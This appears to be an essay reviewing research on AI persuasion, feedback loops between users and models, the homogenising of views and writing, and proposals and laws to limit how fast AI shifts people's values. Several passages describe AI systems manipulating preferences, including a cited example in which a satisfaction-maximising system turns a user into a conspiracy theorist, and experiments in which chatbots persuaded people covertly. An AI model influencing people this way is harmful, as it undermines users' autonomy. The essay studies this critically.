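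In September 2026, 2,782 people from Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later. Talking to AI or to a canvasser no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

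This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults' views seldom change for good. But in a 2024 experiment that Linch describes, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Two months is much shorter than ten, so the results may not conflict.

A new opinion might fade for at least two reasons. People might compare it with their other views, find that it doesn't fit and drop it, in which case coherence has checked the change within the settling time. Or they might just forget the conversation. The follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be reassuring about values, because a person who forgets an argument hasn't tested it and may be just as easy to persuade the next time.

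### One subject at a time

People in the first three experiments on British policy could come back for more sessions on other subjects. The 4,055 participants, including those in the control group, had about 16,000 conversations, or roughly four each. AI could therefore have moved the same person's opinion on several policies. But the main results measure each conversation's effect on its own subject, so they don't show whether anyone's general outlook changed.

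Costello and colleagues found signs of several beliefs changing together. In an exploratory analysis, people who heard the case for one conspiracy theory became more inclined to believe others that the conversation hadn't covered, and people who heard the case against it became less inclined to. Coppock and Green found nothing like this when people read opinion pieces on transport or taxes. One possible reason is that conspiracy theories share an assumption. Someone convinced that the government has hidden one thing has some reason to suspect it of hiding another, whereas an argument about railways gives few people a reason to reconsider taxes.

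If that is right, AI could change a whole group of views by changing an assumption they share. Many values probably rest on such assumptions, for instance that parents generally know what is good for their children. But the evidence comes from beliefs about conspiracies, among people who were unsure to begin with.

None of these studies tested whether AI changes a broad range of people's values, so they can neither confirm nor refute the argument's second premise.

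### Could small effects add up?

The best case that AI could change many people's views at once starts with how people already use it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and nobody has to persuade them to pay attention. Chatbots can also change people's minds without anyone intending it. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced conspiracy beliefs by about as much as one told to persuade.

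People also seem to argue less with AI than with each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. This matters for the piecemeal condition because arguing back can lead people to compare a new view with their other beliefs. If they don't bother to argue, they may never make that comparison.

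If most people consult the same few models, many of them will get similar advice. The AI in Gorodnichenko and Heil's experiment generally told people to cut back. Friends and relatives don't push everybody the same way, because some say to save and others say to spend.

Even the covert chatbot's effect may not be small by historical standards. One percentage point every eight weeks would be 6.5 points a year, more than three times the pace at which American support for same-sex marriage rose. The comparison is rough because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, rather than pushing the whole group in one direction. An effect of one point could also be partly due to chance. Even so, a company could change a society's views faster than they normally change with far less persuasive power than the open conversation had.

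There is also a good case that the effects won't add up. The longest of these experiments ran for eight weeks and hardly moved anyone. Practice with AI may make people harder to persuade, since Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were more resistant, although people who trusted AI more were easier to move. Models from different companies can push in opposite directions, as the four newer ones did when the researchers told them to promote conspiracy theories. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, that most people will go on seeing little political news, and that it will still be difficult to change many people's opinions for long.

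The sceptics seem to have the stronger case on policy opinions. But the experiments provide much less evidence about views on family, work and how to treat other people, which are the subjects people are most likely to want advice on.

How far a chatbot can move opinion over time depends heavily on how the effects fade. If they fade steadily, at the rate implied by a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, a chatbot that added one point every eight weeks would move opinion by at most about 3.4 points, however long it continued. If instead about a seventh of each shift is permanent and the rest fades, opinion would keep moving by nearly one point a year, about four times the median pace in Rosenfeld's data, on every subject where the chatbot kept persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up measured each person's views only once, so it can't show which of these is closer to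 the truth.

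## Can feedback between people and AI shift many values together?

In the persuasion experiments, people's opinions mostly drifted back after the conversations ended. In ordinary use, people keep talking to AI, and later models may learn from what they write in those conversations. If a view becomes more common among users, the next model may repeat it to them, which could keep it from fading even if nobody intends this or tries to persuade anyone.

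Such a loop would move many values together only if it influenced opinions on many subjects, and there is some reason to think it would. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models tend to express mainstream opinions, especially those of well-off people in English-speaking countries. A model that favors these opinions on raising children probably also favors them on religion and care of the elderly. Text also influences AI in return. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that after xAI's Grok 4 processed 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, its stance on political questions changed more than a quarter of the time.

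### A belief that comes back as evidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of the feedback loop. They were interested in lock-in, a state in which a belief or value has become dominant and very hard to dislodge. Their model has *N* members, one of them an AI system and the rest its users, who all want to estimate the same unknown number. In each round:

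1. Each user measures the number, with some random error, and averages the result with her earlier measurements. This is her private evidence, and her confidence in it grows with the number of measurements.
2. She combines it with what the AI told her in the last round. Her trust in the AI, λ2, is the weight she gives to the AI's confidence. At 1 she takes it at face value, and at 0.1 she counts a tenth of it.
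3. Meanwhile, the AI combines what all the users believed in the last round, with a weight of λ1 on each user's confidence, and tells everyone the result.

The trouble comes from double counting. Suppose a user thinks the number is about 7. The AI includes her view in its answer, and she treats that answer as independent support, although part of it is her own opinion. She becomes more confident, and the AI picks up her extra confidence and passes it on to the other users, who also mistake it for independent support.

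To see when this gets out of hand, follow one unit of confidence from the AI. Each of the *N* − 1 users adds λ2 units to her own confidence, and the AI then takes back λ1 of each addition. One unit therefore returns as (*N* − 1)λ1λ2 units. With 101 members, the outcome depends on trust as follows:

| Trust in each direction | What one unit returns as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 | The echo dies out and beliefs approach the truth |
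| 0.1 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 | Beliefs still approach the truth, but people become overconfident |
| 0.2 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 | The echo keeps growing and everyone settles on a wrong number |

In the last case, the echo of an early belief is about a million times stronger after ten trips. Each user has taken only 20 more measurements in that time, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing. The equations imply that the first two rounds of measurements end up with three quarters of the total weight, no matter how long people keep measuring.

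The wrong number may still be close to the truth, though, because the early errors of 100 people mostly cancel out. With trust of 0.2, the group would typically miss the truth by less than a tenth of one person's usual error. The greater harm is that the group can no longer learn. If everyone had started with the same prejudice, their errors wouldn't have cancelled out, and later evidence couldn't have corrected them.

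Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how much weight the AI gives each user. With 100 million users, trust of only 0.0001 in each direction would reach it. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one person, λ1 would be 1/(*N* − 1), and beliefs would lock in only if users trusted the AI's confidence more than their own. Lock-in would also require very high trust if each user had a separate assistant that learned only from them, because λ1λ2 alone would have to exceed 1. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical study of how AI affects writing, likewise finds that shared models can greatly reduce diversity and that personalised ones can preserve it.

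Lock-in needn't be permanent even in this model. If users came to trust the AI much less, so that each unit returned as less than one, the feedback would fade and their own measurements would count again.

### Do values behave like an unknown number?

The model assumes that the number has a true value and that everyone keeps getting new evidence about it. Many philosophers deny that there are true answers about values. Even if there are, nobody gets regular measurements of what grown children owe their parents. The nearest thing is experience, such as a year looking after a sick father, and two people can draw opposite conclusions from it.

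If there is no moral truth, nobody can lock in a false value, but people can still count the same support for a value twice. They may treat an AI's agreement as additional support when the AI only learned the value from people like them. This should especially worry coherentists, for whom agreement is the only support a value can have.

The model also has only one belief in it, so a user who hears the AI's figure can average it with her own, but she can't notice that it conflicts with something else she thinks. Users also don't talk to each other. Letting them talk wouldn't help, because in these equations people who talk can only average their views, and each extra link gives a belief another way to return to the person who held it. Unlike the people in the model, a real critic can give someone a reason to reconsider, as the brother does when he asks his sister about the doctor's patient.

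### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the beliefs were sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority. The topics came from four Reddit debates, including one about whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the simulated people asked the authority for its view and then updated their own. Their instructions described it as an expert, but it got its beliefs from the group. Another AI model scored each belief from 0 at one extreme to 1 at the other.

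On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. Views of Ginsburg began in two camps, with an average of about 0.5. After 200 rounds, they had clustered tightly around 0.9, so the feedback had moved the average a long way before it settled.

The simulation is weak evidence about people. The simulated people were instructed not to call the issue complex and to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, which may explain why they ended up at the extremes. They received no new evidence. They were also 100 copies of one AI model, so they probably had much more in common than 100 people would.

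### Real conversations before and after new versions

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year, on a website other than OpenAI's own. They used AI to pick out the concepts in each conversation and arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is based on how large a branch is needed to hold two concepts picked at random from what users wrote. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

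They first asked whether diversity fell over time. The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When they included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more things to do with a chatbot.

They then looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If a version trained on newer human data feeds people's ideas back to them, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at the switch. It did at all three switches they could study, although one result depended on the measure. They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the bend didn't come from different people joining. All six measures pointed towards lower diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly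 missed significance.

The timing is suggestive because most other influences on what people write change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the human data in its training. For example, it might be better at some tasks and so attract different questions. There are also only three dates, and something else could have happened around any of them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

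Another problem is that the measure captures the topics people write about rather than their opinions on them. A thousand people who all asked about abortion, with half on each side, would count as less diverse than a thousand people who asked about different subjects but agreed on all of them.

### Writing with the same assistant

The evidence is better that AI makes people's work more alike while they are using it. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI and found a small increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the increase at 0.33 standard deviations.

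How much AI makes people's writing alike depends a lot on what they are trying to do. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini. Some people could earn a bonus for originality and the others for quality. The AI's own drafts were very alike, and a number of its stories began with "I woke up". People edited these drafts and asked for changes, which restored much of the variety, but on most measures their texts were still more alike than those written without AI. Among AI users, the bonus for originality made the pitches more varied, but its effect on the stories was too uncertain to support a conclusion. People with more experience of AI used more of its text and produced more similar work, so practice may not solve the problem.

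AI can also affect which position a text takes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Among those who had it write much of their essay, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people without AI. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI. But people chose how heavily to use it, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let AI write their essay.

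AI suggestions influence more than the sentences people copy. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that when AI suggested text on a topic, the topic was more likely to appear in the final essay, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly.

It is less clear whether any of this lasts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had written one essay with AI wrote another without it a week later, and the second showed no traces of AI. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes researchers who see preliminary signs that people's work stays similar after they stop using AI. Some words clearly do spread. Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research in which words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in spontaneous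 speech within two years of its release.

### Do similar texts mean similar values?

People can write alike and still disagree. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three AI models rewrite thousands of human-written texts. The complexity of the writing varied 21% to 50% less afterwards, but 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals.

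However, that score can miss a change that matters. In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. An AI model that was supposed to correct the grammar used nearly the same words to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages.

Variety in wording and variety in ideas can even move in opposite directions. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared the admissions essays of 372,793 university applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas.

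AI can change the ideas in a text without changing the writer's values. A woman who lets AI write a balanced essay about money may still be sure that money makes people happy. AI also makes it harder to tell what she thinks from her writing. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the rewriting study, AI weakened the link between how often people mention friends and how much they value loyalty, though the link between religious words and a concern for purity remained.

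But texts can matter even when their writers haven't changed their minds, because AI companies train models on what people write. If a million people submit balanced essays that they don't believe, the next model may learn that most people are undecided. Its answers could then influence people who wrote none of those essays.

Texts can also change what an institution rewards. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, where a detection tool had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. They chose papers that had one review by a person and one by AI. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average, and put less weight on clarity and importance and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at a larger scale. Researchers who want their papers accepted then have a reason to adopt the same priorities. This is closer to a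 change in values than similar word choice is, although it concerns only a few standards in one profession.

### Too many planks replaced, or none?

Research on feedback loops mostly predicts entrenchment, in which people can no longer revise their values. The worry about Neurath's boat is nearly the opposite, that people will revise too many values at once.

A loss of diversity fits both predictions. Suppose 60 people in a village of 100 think grown children must take in their old parents, and 40 disagree. If everyone consults an AI system that repeats the majority view, the 40 may change their minds, and the old value becomes entrenched. If the AI favours the minority view, the 60 may be persuaded instead. The village ends up unanimous either way, so a measure of diversity like the one for WildChat can't distinguish between the two outcomes.

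Some entrenchment would help to meet the piecemeal condition. If AI kept most values steady while people argued about a few, people could check those few against many related values that had not changed. But entrenchment would protect bad values as well as good ones. In 1700, a system that learned from Europeans and advised them would have repeated their justifications for slavery.

Both failures could also happen one after the other. In the 100-value example, suppose a widely used AI differs from the society on 60 values, and people adopt its view on all 60 within two years. Because values take five years to settle, all 60 are in flux at once. Even if the changes were independent, about 13% of the new values would have all four of their neighbours in flux too. Then the change stops, because people and AI agree and each keeps confirming the other's views. The simulated debate about Ginsburg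 went roughly this way.

A few years later, when the values have stopped changing, people who try to test them again would be checking new values against other new values, like the people whose morality changed overnight. Anyone who has doubts and asks the AI would hear the new view again. This would be worse than either failure alone, because people would have adopted the values without a proper test and then lost the means to correct them.

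The freeze could also come before a rapid shift. If people had deferred to one model for years and a company then replaced it with one that had a different outlook, their values could change quickly on every subject where they still deferred.

### Telling them apart

To find out which of these is happening, researchers would have to ask the same people about many values, several times a year, and record how they use AI. Two years between interviews, as in the General Social Survey's panels, could be too long to catch a quick shift while it was under way. The patterns to look for would be:

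| | Average views | Differences between people | How often people change their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment of majority views | Move towards what most people already thought | Shrink | Less and less |
| Wholesale change | Move away from it on many subjects | May shrink or grow | Much more than before |
| A quick shift, then a freeze | Move away from it, then stop | Shrink | More at first, then less than before |

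To test whether people are stuck, researchers could give them a strong new argument or new evidence and see whether those who rely heavily on AI change their minds less than similar people who don't. This would be a better test than whether their answers stay stable, since people might have good reasons for keeping the same answers.

Some warning signs might appear before values change. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists several conditions researchers could measure, including how few companies provide the models, how similar the models' answers are, how many people use the models and how often they act on the advice.

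None of this would show that AI was the cause, because people who rely on it may differ from those who don't. Qiu and colleagues therefore want randomised experiments. They think AI companies are best placed to run them, but suggest outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

Assigning individuals to different chatbots would test only AI's influence on people, which is half of the loop. To test the whole loop, a company would have to give separate communities their own models, retrain each model on its own community's conversations, and see whether the communities' values moved further than those of similar communities whose models never learned from them. That would take years and would deliberately expose some communities to the process people worry about.

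## How could the pace of AI persuasion be limited?

Lawmakers or AI companies could limit how much AI writes to people, how long people talk to it, which methods of persuasion it may use, or how far it moves their preferences. The last limit addresses the worry most directly, but it is the hardest to apply because people's preferences also change for other reasons. Someone who cares less about money after a year of talking to a chatbot might have changed in the same way without it.

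### Influence compared with what?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that an AI system influences a person if the person's preferences are likely to develop differently with it than with a system that does nothing. They call the development with the inactive system "natural", though it includes the effects of everything else in the person's life, such as friends and advertising.

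The simpler check of asking people afterwards whether they are happy with the change fails, as one of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows. Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first one lowers his satisfaction by 100 points and each later one raises it by 100. A system that maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at the time will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two chances to show him something. Afterwards Bob approves of the change, as the people whose morality changed overnight approved of their new morality.

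Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and found that all eight either allow bad influence or are too cautious. A system that serves the person's final preferences is free to change them into whatever is easiest to satisfy, while one that serves his first preferences may keep him from ever changing his mind. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if he would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences he could come to have, and in Bob's case no action meets that condition.

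Developers can also limit how far ahead a system plans. A system that learns from one exchange at a time can't learn to wear down somebody's view of marriage over ten conversations. But some bad influence takes only one step. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, and a system that plans one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

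Another approach is to ask people in advance how they want their preferences to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these wishes "preference-change preferences". A woman may be glad for a friend's argument to change her views on religion, but object if an advertisement does it without her noticing. Franklin and colleagues were mainly interested in the method of influence, so their approach would probably allow fifty honest arguments in a week. But people could also have preferences about pace. The same woman might want to rethink religion this year and leave her views on marriage alone.

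A user might limit how far an AI assistant can change her views and then, after some persuasion, ask it to lift the limit. It is unclear what the assistant should then do. Carroll and colleagues give an example of the same problem, in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order her a burger.

### An influence budget

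One of Carroll and colleagues' eight rules allows no influence at all, because preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. The obvious way to relax it is to allow a fixed amount. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a limit, which they call bounded influence. They want it to restrict both how far a system shifts people's preferences and how quickly. It has five steps:

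1. Choose a baseline policy, which is the behaviour to compare the system with. This could be a system that intervenes as little as possible or, in education, a human tutor.
2. Estimate the person's expected preferences at each time *t*, once with the system and once under the baseline policy.
3. Measure the distance between the two. This gap is Δ(*t*).
4. Add up the gaps over the whole period, and require that Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*. The ceiling *B* is the influence budget.
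5. Also require that Δ(*t*) ≤ δmax at every time *t*.

Suppose a daughter would rate her duty to look after her father at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a chatbot has lowered her rating to 0.6. This gap of 0.1 uses 0.1 of the budget if it lasts a month and 1.2 if it lasts a year.

Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can miss some influence completely. If a system were equally likely to push her rating down to 0.5 or up to 0.9, her expected rating would still be 0.7 and the gap would be zero. A company that applied the formula to the average across its users would have the same problem. The chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment argued against whatever each person already thought, so its effects on people with opposite views could have cancelled out in the average.

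### Does the limit slow change down?

Kanwal and Tran introduce δmax as a limit on the speed of change. But it caps the size of the gap at each moment, not how fast the gap grows. With a δmax of 0.1, a system may open the whole gap in one step. The budget does depend on timing, as four ways of reaching the same gap within 20 periods show:

| How the gap opens | Largest gap | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
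| Jumps to 0.1 in period 1 and stays there | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Grows evenly, reaching 0.1 in period 20 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Jumps to 0.1 in period 11 and stays there | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Jumps to 0.1 in period 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All four changes satisfy δmax. The budget depends on how long a gap lasts, so it favours late changes over early ones, whether they are sudden or gradual, and does not reliably limit speed. A budget of 1.5 would rule out the immediate jump and allow the even drift, but a budget of 1.02 would rule out the drift and allow the sudden jump in period 11.

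It also keeps counting changes that people have tested and accepted. If AI persuades a man in January to visit his mother more often, and he has been glad of it ever since, the gap still uses up some of the budget in December. Under the piecemeal condition, a value that people have tested no longer counts as changing and can help them test others.

In one way δmax is much stricter than a limit on pace, because the system may never move anyone further than δmax from where they would otherwise be, however long it runs. Neurath thought sailors could rebuild their whole ship if they did it gradually. Bounded influence would stop AI from helping people rebuild all their values, however slowly, but would let it make a change within δmax all at once.

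There are at least two ways to turn the rule into a limit on pace. One is to restart the comparison from people's current preferences after each settling time. If the settling time were five years, AI could move people by 0.1 every five years, although it could still make two quick jumps, one just before a restart and one just after. Another is to cap how much the difference from the baseline can change from one period to the next. A cap of 0.005 would allow only the even drift in the table. The cap would have to track each preference separately, because a system could keep the total gap at 0.1 while shifting it from one value to another every month. Under either version, AI could still move people a long way in small steps.

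### Does it limit how many values change?

This depends on how one measures distance, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. The options they mention include Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and summed distance (the sum of the sizes of the changes).

Suppose AI moves 50 values by 0.01 each. The Euclidean distance is √(50 × 0.01²), or about 0.07, while the summed distance is 50 × 0.01, or 0.5. If δmax is 0.1, the change is within the limit by Euclidean distance but five times the limit by summed distance.

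The Euclidean measure therefore protects the piecemeal condition poorly, because it allows more total change when a system spreads its influence over many values. Under a cap of 0.1, the system could move one value by 0.1, or it could move all 100 values in the earlier example by 0.01 each, for ten times the total change. A developer who trained a system to influence people as much as possible within this cap would be training it to change many values at once.

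The summed distance removes that reward, but it gives the same total for 50 values that each move by 0.01 as for one value that moves by 0.5. The piecemeal condition distinguishes between these cases. If 50 values barely move, people can probably still use all of them as tests. If one value moves by 0.5, people may have given it up, but they have 99 others to test its replacement. The danger comes when many values each move a long way within one settling time, so a better rule would cap the number of values that move by more than, say, 0.2 in that time.

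Even a count of value changes would not distinguish ten changes spread over ten subjects from ten linked changes in beliefs about old age. The count would also depend on how finely the list divides values.

Kanwal and Tran have a separate constraint for coherence, but it doesn't fill this gap. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and values. At each time *t*, *D*(*t*) measures how much the layers disagree about what to do. The constraint adds these up and sets a ceiling:

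*D*(0) + γ*D*(1) + γ²*D*(2) + … + γᵀ*D*(*T*) ≤ ε

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflicts less weight, and ε is the amount of conflict allowed. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a man who works to support his family, but whose long hours start to harm it. They would have him change the goal, perhaps by working less. But he could also end the conflict by caring less about his family, and that would score just as well under the formula.

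The constraint measures conflict between layers at a given moment and doesn't compare a person's values with the ones she held before. If AI replaced all her values at once with others that fitted her wants and goals perfectly, *D* would be zero. The people whose morality changed overnight might well pass. They would probably also pass a constraint that Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, which tests whether people approve of what happened to them, judged by the preferences they end up with.

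A constraint on factual error is more useful here. It forbids a system from making people's beliefs less accurate, on average, where their preferences depend on those beliefs. That would rule out the false claim about ringing home from the school office, which a check for coherence with the father's other values couldn't detect.

### Shorter and slower replies

Limiting what a system sends is much easier than measuring what people prefer. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted how much text an AI could deliver in a given time. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers shortened them to about 51 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds, roughly matching the length and speed of elite debaters' replies.

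The study compared the slowed AI with unrestricted AI and with 43 of the debaters, who had returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved someone, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, the debaters shifted opinion by 9.7 points out of 100. Slowing the AI reduced the shift it produced by 4.2 points, so that it moved opinion no more than the coached debaters did.

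The slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after hours of extra training. It kept about 70% of its effect while using less than a fifth as many words per reply. The researchers imposed the shorter messages and the delay together, so the experiment can't show which reduced the AI's persuasiveness more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think unrestricted AI is more persuasive mainly because it fits in more factual claims. The restriction cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and this number predicted persuasion very well across their groups of human and AI persuaders. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters seem to have made fewer than five claims per conversation and still did as well as the slowed AI. The slowed AI also made two thirds fewer claims but lost less than a third of its effect, so a cap would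 probably have to be very tight to make AI unpersuasive.

A tight cap would also deprive people of information. People rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower both on how much they had learned from it and on how strong its arguments were. This is a loss if the missing claims were true. Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that instructing an AI to argue accurately is a better way to counter false claims.

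Slower replies might also help by giving people time to compare an argument with what they already think, but there isn't much sign that slower conversations with human persuaders led people to test arguments better. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether AI's long, rapid messages had left people less chance to do this. If so, AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, because views adopted without much thought tend not to last. But at least as large a share of AI's effect lasted.

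A cap on each reply also doesn't limit the number of replies, so someone who gets a short answer can ask another question or raise a new subject. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so limiting time spent with AI might slow persuasion more than capping each reply. A time limit would also do less harm to someone who wants a long document translated quickly.

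### What the law limits now

Several governments have made rules about long conversations with AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. Lawmakers were mostly worried about dependence. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes China's draft rules as a response to addiction and other psychological harms. The New York legislator Alex Bores argued that reminding users that the companion is an AI interrupts their growing emotional attachment, according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*.

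| Rule | What it requires | Does it limit the pace of persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | A notice at the start and at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human | No |
| California, in force since January 2026 | For users known to be minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Barely, since they can carry on |
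| China, draft of December 2025 | A request to take a break after two hours of continuous use | Barely, for the same reason |
| California, signed in September 2026 | Limits on chatbot sessions, to protect children | Yes, to the extent that it cuts their hours |
| European Union | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm | No, it limits the methods |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the duty to remind minors to take breaks. New York's notice is similar, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) doesn't mention breaks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the two-hour rule in the Chinese draft. Five Chinese agencies published the final measures in April 2026, and according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), they took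 effect on 15 July.

In the persuasion experiments, conversations that moved people's opinions by 13 points typically lasted 14 minutes. A teenager in California could have twelve conversations of that length, each on a different subject, before the first reminder to take a break, which comes after three hours. Even a reminder every 15 minutes would help only if people acted on it.

A limit on session length, by contrast, takes the decision away from the user. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the session limits as part of a set of bills to protect children. Of these rules, the session limits come closest to limiting pace. But children could still spend the permitted time on any number of subjects, or switch to another company's chatbot if the limit applied to each service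 separately.

An earlier version of California's companion chatbot law addressed the amount of use more directly. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This could have slowed persuasion without stopping anyone who wanted to talk to a chatbot.

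The European ban isn't specific to AI companions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes the proposed wording, which covered techniques that work below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The ban applied only if the technique impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The final version, which began to apply in February 2025, kept these conditions. An AI system that used only honest arguments could therefore try to change fifty of a person's values in a month without breaking the ban. None of the rules in the table limits how many values AI can change at once.

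### Should harmful values have to wait?

Some values should disappear as fast as possible. If AI could persuade a million violent husbands this year that they must not hit their wives, it would be terrible to make that take five years. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a system against no intervention is a poor guide when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence, and that the system may then have to intervene.

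The piecemeal condition allows for this better than the formula does, because it lets a society drop one harmful value overnight if the values around it stay in place. The husbands would still believe that they should protect their families and that the strong shouldn't bully the weak, and could see that the new view fits these beliefs. A cap on the number of changing values would allow this change, while a δmax of 0.1 would stop it almost at the start.

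A cap on the number of value changes would sometimes delay a good change because other changes had come first. Exempting changes to harmful values would solve this only if the people writing the exemptions knew which values were harmful. In 1700, European lawmakers would probably have listed religious doubt as harmful, but not slavery. A cap without exemptions avoids that mistake, but it delays good changes as well as bad ones, so people harmed by a bad value suffer for longer.

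A limit on AI would do less harm because people could still persuade one another. The campaigners in Maine could have held all their conversations about same-sex marriage under any of these rules. The limit would do more harm if campaigners had come to depend on AI to write their letters and find their arguments.

### Do people have a right to hear the arguments?

Many philosophers think it is acceptable to persuade people by giving them good reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues separate rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They cite a standard view in medical ethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason. If that is right, it is paternalistic for a company to withhold a good argument from an adult because she has changed her mind too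 often this year.

The condition that values change piecemeal gives companies little reason to limit how fast AI changes one person's values, because a woman who rethinks her whole life in a month still has people around her who can argue for the old values. So a limit could apply to AI's combined effect on a population rather than to individual conversations.

That creates a new problem, because an assistant might then refuse her an argument on the strange grounds that too many of her neighbours had already found it convincing. It would be fairer for the assistant to keep giving the argument but add the best objections, including those that people with the older view would make. She would then hear more arguments, including some of the criticism she might otherwise get from people who disagreed with her. This would probably slow the change too, although someone would have to test that.

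El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction is also hard to apply. In their example, a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and shames the client about his body. They also note that a long exchange with AI allows persuasion in steps so small that people may not notice them. Even if each step were a good argument, people would lose the chance to ask whether they wanted to go where the steps were leading. This is a reason to tell users how far their views have moved, which would not restrict anyone's access to arguments.

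### Who chooses the baseline?

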